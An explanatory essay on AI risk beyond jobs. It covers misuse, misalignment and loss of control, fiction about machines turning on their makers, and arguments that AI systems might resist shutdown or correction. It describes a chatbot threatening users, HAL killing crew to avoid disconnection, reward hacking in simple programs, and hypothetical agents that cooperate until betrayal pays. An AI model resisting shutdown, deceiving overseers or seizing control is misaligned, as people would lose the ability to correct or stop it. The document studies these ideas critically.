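# What AI could do to society beyond jobs, and the fear that it will turn on its makers

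## What the worries are about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people need intelligence to do, such as writing a letter, planning a journey or recognising a face. Public argument about its effects often starts with jobs, but people also fear that criminals will use it, that a machine will one day turn on its makers, and that daily reliance on it will change how people learn, form friendships, decide what is true and govern themselves. The fear that artificial beings will turn on their creators is much older than AI, and the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called it the Frankenstein complex.

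### Language models and AI agents

Most of the current debate is about language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, run on such models. The program takes the beginning of a passage, calculates which words are likely to follow, adds a word or part of one, and calculates again. It learns to do this through training instead of following rules written by programmers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the program consists of layers of simple connected units, and when it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections until it does better.

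Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, but it has no consistent manner of its own, and it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort. In post-training, developers train the model to behave as they want. They give it worked examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which means rewarding outputs they like and penalising ones they dislike. Human raters judge some of these outputs, and automatic checks can judge mathematics or computer code.

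During pretraining, a model learns from whatever people have written on the internet, including stories about murderous computers, unless developers filter it out. Developers then try to shape its behavior in post-training, but they only partly succeed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do after training.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, taking many steps by itself. The tools might be a web browser, a memory or control of a computer. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are an everyday example. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot stays switched on, monitors the user's email and calendar, and flags changes the user may have missed. It browses websites on its own remote computer and, with permission,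 signs in to the user's accounts. It can also make purchases, though the user confirms every payment. How much damage an agent can do depends a good deal on what it can reach and what it may do without asking.

### Three routes to harm

A fraudster generates a recording of a young man's voice and plays it over the phone to his grandmother to get money from her. This is misuse, in which a person intends the harm and the AI system works as it should. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the safety report's finding that many tools for making such fakes cost little or nothing, require no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. Such fraud is well documented, but nobody has systematically measured how common it is or how much people lose to it.

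Harm can also come from a system that acts against its makers' wishes. An early version of one leading chatbot occasionally threatened its users, and one message began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Neither the developer nor the user had asked for this. Researchers call it misalignment, which means a system's pursuit of ends that its makers did not intend. "Pursuit" overstates what this chatbot did, since it wrote some threatening sentences and took no further action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which includes the episode, leaves open whether such cases foreshadow anything worse. Misalignment is also narrower than error, since a chatbot that invents a court case has malfunctioned but need not be pursuing any end.

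The most extreme outcome of this route is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the chance. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing and related sciences, all raised the possibility. Experts still disagree about how likely it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems lacked the necessary abilities at the time, but the report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and AI agents have changed quickly since.

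The remaining worry is that ordinary use of AI could change society even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Suppose a man lets a chatbot write every difficult letter he has to send. He saves time and the letters are good, but he gets less practice at working out what he thinks, and early evidence suggests that this sort of reliance can weaken critical thinking. For one man, that is a private matter and may be a reasonable trade-off. If most people do the same, their society changes in a way that none of them chose and no company intended.

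This last worry therefore depends on how many people use AI, and very many now do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Six in ten read the AI-written summaries above search results, so AI reaches some people who never open a chatbot. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that, by OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users worldwide in August 2026 and had 1.2 billion by late September. Use varies by age and country. Roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based largely on data from Microsoft Windows users, put adoption above 50% of working-age people in Singapore and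 the United Arab Emirates and below 10% in many poorer countries.

Real cases will not always follow a single route. A person might deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that such systems ought to be free, and this misuse would lead to loss of control. People might also lose control passively, by handing so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, even if no system resisted them. The routes are still worth distinguishing, because an argument against one often does not refute the others. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this point in *ASI existential risk* (2025) about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the technology could threaten humanity's survival even if every system obeyed its owner, so the many people who find it implausible that a system would go "rogue" are mistaken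 to conclude that there is no such threat. In his view, the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the ease with which people could then create other dangerous technologies.

### Existential risk, extinction and control

Philosophers call the largest threats "existential risks". The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but he counts neither as existential because humanity could eventually recover.

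Risk in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who carried it out could not be sure. He adds that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because there is no second attempt. This is partly why so much writing on the subject consists of argument and imagined cases rather than data, and why sceptics find it hard to tell from fiction.

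Extinction is only one of the outcomes that the definition covers. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the highest level of technology it could have reached;
- flawed realisation, in which it gets there in a form that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later wrecks them for good.

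The philosopher Toby Ord has a shorter definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), he describes an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis). He sorts these catastrophes by what they would leave behind: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation locked into a terrible form.

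Both definitions are somewhat less firm than they look. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that a biological species marks the limits of what is worth preserving. Taken literally, this means that if machines replaced people altogether, whether the result was an existential catastrophe would depend on what kind of life the machines went on to lead. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion "not completely clear" for other reasons too. One can define a catastrophe by how things finally turn out or by how the prospects looked beforehand, and one can measure the loss in potential or in expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Most discussion of AI uses a simpler definition, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic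 damage to humanity's future.

The plain sense still covers two outcomes that people often confuse, human extinction and the permanent loss of human control. They can happen together. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. But either can happen alone. Bostrom also considers a terrorist who engineers a virus to end the human race. If an AI system helped with the design, humanity could die out even though the system followed its instructions throughout.

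Ord dwells on the opposite case, in which humanity survives but loses control. In the chapter of his book reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he writes that an AI takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could easily still be an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently given up their say over the future. He compares humanity's present position with that of chimpanzees, which still exist but cannot choose their own future as people can. Ord allows that people who lost control might, with luck, get a good or decent outcome, but they could not correct a bad one. He also describes how people could lose control gradually, without any seizure of power, by handing more and more decisions to AI systems. So knowing that AI will not kill everyone would not settle whether people will keep running their own affairs.

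### Pictures that came before the machines

People imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* recounts that nearly 3,000 years ago, Homer described the god Hephaestus forging women of gold to help him move about his workshop. Apollonius Rhodius later wrote of Talos, a bronze giant who guarded the island of Crete. The modern word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial servants rise up against their masters. Researchers at Cambridge who studied such stories found that many of them are about control. People make a tool they cannot master, or the tool acquires a will of its own and attacks them.

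Because fiction depicted AI before it existed, real AI arrived "pre-loaded with meaning", as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research institute, puts it. It attracts attention out of proportion to what it can do. Researchers at the centre argue that talk about a new technology can affect how companies develop it, how governments regulate it and what the public thinks of it. They point to the sensational and misinformed stories that once surrounded nuclear energy, genetic engineering and stem cells. Experience also shapes what people associate with AI, at least in the United States. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*.

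The old pictures of robot armies can mislead both people who laugh at them and people who are frightened by them, even where there is something to worry about. Bostrom, who takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, thought it extremely unlikely that humanity would perish in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability, a scenario he called common in the mass media. Ord, in a book excerpt that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), blames Hollywood and the media for the idea that a takeover would require robots at all. He argues that a system that can produce only words, pictures and sounds might persuade or coerce people into doing the physical work, much as dictators have always relied on others to act for them.

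The stories still have value. Sarah Dillon, one of the leaders of the Cambridge project, regards science fiction as a vast body of thought experiments about what might happen and wants researchers to treat it as a dataset. Her colleague Kanta Dihal is warier of how people use it. Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules that his fictional robots must obey, appear in a 100-page report by the US Navy. She finds this "slightly terrifying", because Asimov devised the laws to drive plots and would have had no story to tell if they worked perfectly. Writers choose failures that make good stories, so the number of tales in which machines rebel is no guide to how often real ones would.

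## What goes wrong in Frankenstein, R.U.R. and 2001

The trouble starts differently in *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although people tend to remember all three as the story of a thinking being that turns on its makers. Victor Frankenstein's creature becomes violent after its maker and nearly everyone else it meets have driven it away. Karel Čapek's robots revolt when people have already given them the world's work and weapons. The computer HAL kills when it learns that its crewmates plan to disconnect it. Someone who fears that AI will repeat these stories could therefore fear several different things, and a safeguard against one might do nothing about the others.

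### Frankenstein: the making or the neglect

In the novel *Frankenstein*, Victor, a young man from Geneva, discovers how to give life to dead matter and builds an artificial man. When it opens its eyes, he is disgusted and runs from the room. The creature follows him to his bedroom, smiles and tries to speak, and Victor runs again. They do not meet for another two years. Most people know the story from films, which added a crazed assistant who steals a criminal's brain by mistake and a creature that wakes up murderous. The political theorist Langdon Winner retells the original at length in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) to show how it differs.

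In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), the creature wants company. It hides near a cottage, learns to talk and then to read by following what the family inside say and do, and goes on to books that include *Paradise Lost*. It finds Victor's diary in a coat pocket and learns who made it. About a third of the novel is in the creature's own words, so readers hear its case at length. When it shows itself to the family, they are terrified. Later it kills Victor's young brother. Winner calls this death unintended, but in the novel the creature seizes the boy by the throat after hearing his family name, and it remembers feeling "exultation and hellish triumph" over the body.

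The creature then asks Victor for a female companion and promises that the two of them will live far away from people. Victor agrees, and for the first time he admits that a creator has duties towards his creature. Halfway through the work he changes his mind. He fears that the companion, who has sworn nothing, might refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed, and that the pair might have children whose descendants could endanger the human species. He tears the unfinished body apart while the creature watches. It takes revenge by killing his closest friend and then his bride, and Victor dies while hunting it across the Arctic. In History's article on early imaginings of AI, the killing begins when Victor refuses to make the companion. In the novel the creature has already killed Victor's young brother by then, so Victor has good reason to doubt its promises.

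In one long-standing reading, Victor's mistake was to create life at all, a power people should not have, and everything else follows from that. Shelley gave this reading plenty of support. Her subtitle compares Victor to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, and Victor himself warns his listener "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". In the introduction she added in 1831, she wrote that any human attempt to mock the Creator's work would be "supremely frightful". But according to the Marymount University editors who annotated the first edition, Victor's own hubris is to blame in the 1818 text, while in the 1831 text he is at the mercy of fate or chance.

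Other readers blame what Victor did after he made the creature. For Winner, the novel is about what becomes of things whose makers don't take enough care of them. Victor puts something powerful into the world without thinking about where it will live or how people will receive it, then tries to forget it. Winner thought whole societies now treat their technology this way. They adopt it, stop paying attention to how it works, and later find that it has rearranged their lives.

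The French thinker Bruno Latour (2014) drew a similar moral in his essay *Love Your Monsters*. He wrote that Victor's crime was to abandon the creature, and quoted its plea: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Latour was writing about environmental politics. He wanted people to keep inventing and intervening in nature, but to take responsibility for unexpected consequences and keep dealing with them, as parents do with children.

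The choice of reading matters in practice, because the remedy is to stop if the making was wrong, but to stay and take responsibility if the neglect was wrong. The epigraph on Shelley's title page, from *Paradise Lost*, fits both readings. Adam asks God, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" Winner takes this as the complaint of a neglected creature, but Adam is also complaining that God made him at all.

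The text best supports neglect as the explanation for the creature's violence, since the creature begins gentle and describes this convincingly. It is harder to say whether better care would have prevented the harm. The cottagers and other strangers attack the creature because of how it looks, and a loving Victor could not have changed that. Victor's destruction of the companion also fits this reading poorly. It is the only time he thinks carefully about what he is about to release, but by then he has no safe choice left, and his caution leads directly to more deaths.

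In *Love Your Scapegoats*, the Australian writer Clive Hamilton objected that the novel would need a different plot to serve Latour's purpose. In his version, Victor is only an anxious assistant who runs away, and the true creator is his chemistry professor, who glories in the monster and would not need to be told to love it. Guillermo del Toro's 2025 film moves in the same direction. In an interview replayed in WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, del Toro said he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros". He also gave Victor a wealthy backer, a war profiteer, who is not in Shelley's book.

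### R.U.R.: a world that had stopped working

Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* (Rossum's Universal Robots) in 1920, a century after *Frankenstein*, and moved the creation of life from a student's room to a factory. His robots are living bodies made from an artificial substance, so they are more like Frankenstein's creature than the metal machines that the word "robot" now suggests.

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* have two inventors with opposite motives. In the 1923 English version, the factory's manager, Harry Domin, explains that old Rossum was a scientist who wanted to make real people to prove that God was unnecessary. He spent ten years making a man who lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted to make a product, so he left out everything that doesn't help with weaving or counting, such as feeling happy, playing the piano and going for walks. When Domin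 asks a visitor, Helena Glory, what sort of worker is best from a practical point of view, she suggests the most honest and hard-working, but he tells her it is the cheapest.

At first these robots want nothing. Helena has come on behalf of a humanitarian league to improve their lives, but she finds they have no complaints and no fear of death. She marries Domin and stays. Within ten years, Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, has secretly changed the formula at her urging to make some of the robots more like people. One of them, Radius, tells her it wants no master and would like to be a master itself. Only a few hundred robots are changed, but they lead a worldwide revolt. It succeeds easily because governments have long used robots as soldiers and robots far outnumber people.

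By this time people have stopped having children. Alquist, the company's builder, blames the end of work, which he says has turned them into idle consumers of pleasure. Horrified, Helena burns the only copy of the formula. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They then discover that they cannot make more robots and that he cannot help them. The play ends with two of Gall's robots falling in love, which gives Alquist hope that life will start again.

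While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses to changing the formula. Helena says she asked him to, because she believed that more human robots would understand people and could not hate them. Domin answers that nobody hates human beings more than other human beings do. Busman, who runs the commercial side, thinks a few hundred changed robots among so many could not matter. He blames the total number of robots built, but denies that the managers chose it, because customers everywhere wanted robots and the factory supplied what they ordered.

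Čapek offers several causes for the revolt and does not choose between them. The Cambridge researcher Kanta Dihal stresses exploitation, writing for History that the robots "grow tired of being exploited" and rise up, in keeping with the revolutionary mood of the time. The word "robot" supports her reading, since it comes from a Slavonic term for forced labour. Yet the unchanged robots cannot resent their treatment, so exploitation leads to revolt only after someone has given them the capacity to resent it. Busman's explanation is the most unsettling because it requires no mistake in a laboratory. Each customer made a sensible purchase, and together those purchases made humanity dependent on workers it could not resist.

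Čapek thought that critics paid too much attention to the robots. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply after Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London. He said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". English readers had an altered text for decades. According to the university's notes on the play, the first translator merged two robot characters and considerably toned down the ending, and a 1990s translation restored a chilling last speech by the robot Damon.

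### 2001: a computer facing disconnection

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. It talks pleasantly with the two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and looks after three others in hibernation. Its makers claim that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. Then HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will fail. The astronauts fetch the part, find nothing wrong with it, and hear from Earth that an identical computer disagrees with HAL. They shut themselves in a small pod where HAL cannot hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

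HAL kills Poole while he is outside the ship, switches off the life support of the three sleeping crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* reproduces the exchange in which HAL tells Bowman, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," and adds that it knows about the plan to disconnect it. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units one by one while HAL says it is afraid.

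Kubrick never explains HAL's original error. HAL might have had an ordinary fault, or lied about the broken part for reasons of its own. A recorded message that plays as HAL shuts down shows that HAL was the only one of the waking crew who knew the real purpose of the voyage. This suggests that the secret had something to do with the breakdown, but nobody in the film says so.

In the novel he wrote alongside the film, Clarke explains why HAL fails. HAL had been built to report information accurately, but mission planners ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. Clarke describes the conflict between truth and "concealment of truth" as slowly destroying HAL's integrity. It began to make mistakes and, like a neurotic, could not see them. It turned to killing when it learned that it was to be disconnected, which it could imagine only as total unconsciousness. It acted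 to protect itself and to carry on with its orders alone. A machine might also resist being switched off without feeling any fear, simply because it could not finish its task if it were off.

### Could HAL be guilty?

If HAL's orders were at fault, the people who gave them would seem to be responsible for the deaths. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that HAL might share the blame. He made his case in *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), an essay that MIT Press republished in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*

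Dennett starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, or guilty mind. A person is guilty of murder only if they killed in a culpable state of mind, such as acting on purpose or knowing what would follow. The law does not require any feeling, so HAL could have a guilty mind even if it felt nothing. Dennett thought computers already had simple forms of purpose and belief. He argued that IBM's Deep Blue deserved the credit for beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, because its designers had not found the winning moves and would not have dared to play some of them.

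Deep Blue could not be blamed for anything, because it could do nothing morally wrong on a chessboard and could not think about its own thinking. Dennett held that moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, because only a being that has them can examine its reasons and change them. HAL seems to have these. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like the faulty part before, and it admits to suspicions about the mission that it cannot put out of its mind. Dennett also held that a being that can mean what it says must be able to say things it doesn't mean, and HAL assures Bowman of its enthusiasm for the mission when it badly needs him to believe it.

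So HAL is a candidate for blame, and Dennett goes on to ask whether it has an excuse. He considers the ones that people use:

- *Insanity.* Something like an emotional breakdown, brought on by a damaged chip or by the strain of the mission, would reduce HAL's responsibility as it would a person's.
- *Brainwashing.* HAL's trainers might have left it unable to respond to new evidence or argument. Dennett sees little sign of this apart from the mistake itself.
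- *Duress.* A person who kills because the only alternative is to die may have a defence, and HAL believed that it faced something like death.

Of the three works, Dennett finds the most to discuss in *2001*. If he had to defend HAL in court, he would point out that the disconnection was reversible, since Bowman removed the memory units without destroying them, so Bowman was planning an assault rather than a murder. But HAL may not have known this, and its trainers may be at fault for never explaining it. Dennett adds that HAL may have believed the mission would fail without it, which would make it like a person who values a cause above any life.

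The defence is ingenious but incomplete. Poole and Bowman had at least talked about disconnecting HAL, but the three sleeping crew members had threatened nobody, and self-defence does not usually cover killing people because they might become a danger later. The defence also depends on HAL having the required kind of mind, which Kubrick and Clarke could give it because they were writing fiction. David Stork, who edited the book that first published the essay, wrote in his 2020 introduction to Dennett that for quite some time the guilty mind that matters will belong to a human villain using AI.

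### The golem, Colossus and Skynet

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with sacred words or letters, usually to work for him or protect his community. Jacob Grimm printed a version in 1808, ten years before *Frankenstein*. In his version, the golem grows taller every day, and its maker can stop it only by rubbing out a letter on its forehead. One man waits until he can no longer reach the letter. He tells the golem to bend down and take off his boots, then rubs out the letter, and the falling clay kills him. The golem was still obeying him, but he had waited too long to shut it down safely.

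In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a government faces the same problem. American scientists build a computer to control the country's nuclear missiles and seal it inside a mountain so that neither an enemy nor a frightened president can interfere. Colossus finds that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The machines then combine and take charge of the world to prevent war, which is roughly what their makers had asked for. Dihal told History that the story is an early example of a non-humanoid AI that threatens all of humanity.

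*The Terminator* (1984) has the simplest version of the story. The American military gives control of its weapons to a computer network called Skynet, which decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes aware of itself, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it strikes back, as HAL does. The films show almost nothing of what Skynet wants beyond its own survival, so the makers' error is building and arming it.

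### Asimov's complex and his laws

Isaac Asimov began publishing robot stories around 1940, when he was tired of plots in which robots destroyed their creators. He dismissively called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. In his fiction, the public is so prejudiced against robots that governments ban most of them from Earth. A 1981 story that Dennett kept from a Philadelphia newspaper illustrates some of what Asimov meant. It reported that an industrial robot in Japan had crushed a repairman who had not followed the shutdown instructions. Dennett remarked that machines kill workers somewhere every day, but readers could imagine that this one had a mind and evil intentions.

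Asimov's answer was that engineers put safety features into everything dangerous. Knives have handles and stairs have banisters, he wrote in an introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), and a robot would have its own equivalent. In his stories the manufacturer builds three laws into every robot's brain:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
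2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.

The order of these laws is meant to rule out the older plots. A robot that followed them could not kill its maker in revenge. It would also let people switch it off, because the laws put obedience before survival, whereas HAL put survival first.

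The laws fail in other ways, and Asimov built his plots out of the failures. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place, but they give the order so casually that it is weak. The robot was expensive, so its makers have strengthened the third law. It runs in circles at the distance where the order and the third law balance, until one of the men puts himself in danger and the first law overrides both. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds tells people whatever they want to hear, because it counts hurt feelings as harm. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the manufacturer has removed part of the first law from some robots because robots kept dragging scientists away from minor radiation. An irritated man tells one of the altered robots to get lost, and it hides among dozens of others that look exactly like it.

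Asimov's robots follow their rules and hate no one. The trouble comes from vague words, conflicts between rules, or owners who change the rules for convenience. The most extreme case is "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which the machines that manage the world's economy conclude that protecting people means protecting humanity as a whole, and quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence. Everyone is well off, but nobody can overrule the machines. Asimov presents this as a fairly happy ending, but it is an odd reply to the Frankenstein complex, because the machines have taken control by following the law that was supposed to prevent harm.

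### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Rebellion is only part of what people have imagined about intelligent machines. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what it found into four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear that accompanies it. In each pair, people hope for the benefit while they remain in control and fear what happens if they do not. The examples in the last column below are not from the survey.

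| Hope | Parallel fear | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Victor dreams of banishing disease from the human body |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Domin promises a world without toil, and people stop having children |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other | In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", a man falls in love with a lifelike machine |
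| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people | Colossus and Skynet take over the weapons their makers gave them |

The best-known stories do not fit neatly into one row. In *R.U.R.*, humans become obsolete first, which makes the famous uprising possible. *Frankenstein* belongs partly with alienation, but it is the artificial being who suffers from having no company and asks for a manufactured companion. HAL fits the fear in the last row but not the hope of dominance, because the crew wanted a reliable colleague to run the ship, which is closer to the hope for ease. People cite all three stories as warnings of revolt, but they begin with fairly ordinary wishes for knowledge, cheap labour and dependable help.

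Not every tradition puts rebellion at the centre. In the *One Thousand and One Nights*, travellers looking for the City of Brass find a brass horseman with instructions to rub its hand. When they do, it turns and points them the right way. The tale has a historical parallel in the work of the Banu Musa brothers, who wrote a book in ninth-century Baghdad describing about a hundred devices, including trick jugs and fountains whose water changed shape. Machines in this setting were a source of wonder, and they did what their makers intended. However, the brass horseman has no evident will of its own, so it has less scope to rebel than HAL.

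A closer comparison is *Astro Boy*, the comic that Osamu Tezuka began in Japan in 1952. A scientist builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, is disappointed that the robot does not grow, and sells it to a circus. The story begins much like Victor's, but another scientist takes the robot in, and it becomes a defender of people. Tezuka also thought the danger was real and wrote about robots that fight humans, often after humans have mistreated them, but he chose as his hero a robot that someone had cared for.

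## Why a machine might work against its makers without malice

In the stories, the artificial being usually turns on people for reasons they would recognise in themselves, such as loneliness, resentment or fear. Researchers who take loss of control seriously mostly rely on an argument that needs no such feelings:

1. People give a machine an objective that leaves out some of what they care about.
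2. The machine is good at finding ways to achieve the objective as stated, including ways its makers did not think of.
3. It will usually achieve more if it stays switched on, has more resources and keeps the objective it has.
4. Unless something in its design prevents this, it will therefore tend to resist people who try to switch it off or correct it.

Each step needs its own support, and the support gets weaker towards the end of the list.

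### An objective that leaves something out

The mathematician Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared automatic machines to the magic in old tales, which does exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer as consolation after the factory's machinery kills the son. Wiener thought the same could happen in business and war. A bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity could bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody would buy. A machine for fighting a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since getting enough real experience would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules with a strategy that destroyed the country.

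Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He attributed much of the danger to speed. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but they might understand it too late. For example, the owner of the bottle factory has an off switch but learns only six months later that he should have used it.

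Developers now train most AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, so an objective can go wrong even if nobody writes a foolish instruction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), collects examples from research on small, simple programs. Researchers rewarded one program for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The reward was wrong because it depended on what the program could see. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but also learned the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. This time the reward was reasonable, but nothing in training had separated the intended goal from a similar one.

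These failures were harmless and easy to spot. In a serious version that Thorstad quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Nobody has observed anything like this, and critics find it hard to believe, partly because the system would have to have read all of medicine and still misunderstand the purpose of the request.

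### Staying on as a means to other ends

The AI researcher Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example is a chess-playing robot that chooses actions by how much good chess they lead to. It cannot play while switched off, so it will favour actions that keep it on. It would also benefit from more computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed this logic easily, although some adults at his lectures had angrily disputed it. He expected such tendencies in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, "unless explicitly counteracted". The claim concerns systems built without precautions, so it leaves open how hard the precautions would be.

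Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns without any drive to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other plans. He wrote about instrumental goals instead, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any other aim. Staying in existence is one, since an agent that still exists next year can do more to achieve a goal that lies in the future. Others are better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

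Bostrom also argued that a machine would have reason to keep its final goal, and therefore to resist correction. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and its owners want to change the goal to making staples. The machine would then make fewer paperclips, so the change is a loss by its current goal, however sensible it looks to the owners. Bostrom thought that for software, keeping its goal could matter more than survival, because a program can copy itself and lose little when one copy stops.

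A modest goal does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could recount them in case it had made a mistake, then acquire more equipment to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will continue as long as there is no penalty for checking and it has nothing better to do. A designer could prevent this by penalizing effort, or by letting the agent stop when it is reasonably sure of the count.

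Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a machine could be very intelligent and still not see such behaviour as wrong or pointless, though people sometimes hope it would. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which someone can have plenty of and still use for a bad or silly purpose. Bostrom's thesis is only that such a machine is possible, but he also guessed that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. He made that guess in 2012, before developers were training large models on much of what people have written, and it now looks less certain.

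Bostrom added several qualifications. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, or start late and find that rivals of similar power had already taken the resources it could use. It might also treat people well because this served its goal at the time, but he warned that its behaviour could change at once if it expected to gain more by harming people than by cooperating with them. Its good conduct would then be weak evidence of how it would act with more power.

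### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what kind of machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Earlier researchers had tried to adjust a machine's objective so that it had no reason to avoid shutdown, but at best this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The paper instead considers a robot that aims to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is.

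The robot can take an action that is worth some amount *u* to the human. It can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. A rational human who knows what the action is worth will allow it if *u* is positive and switch the robot off if *u* is negative, so waiting is worth either *u* or 0, whichever is larger.

The robot does not know *u*, so it has to use averages weighted by probability, written E[ ]. Waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], while the best the robot can get by deciding alone is max(E[*u*], 0). Waiting is never worth less, because max(*u*, 0) is at least *u* and at least 0 for every *u*. It is worth strictly more if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

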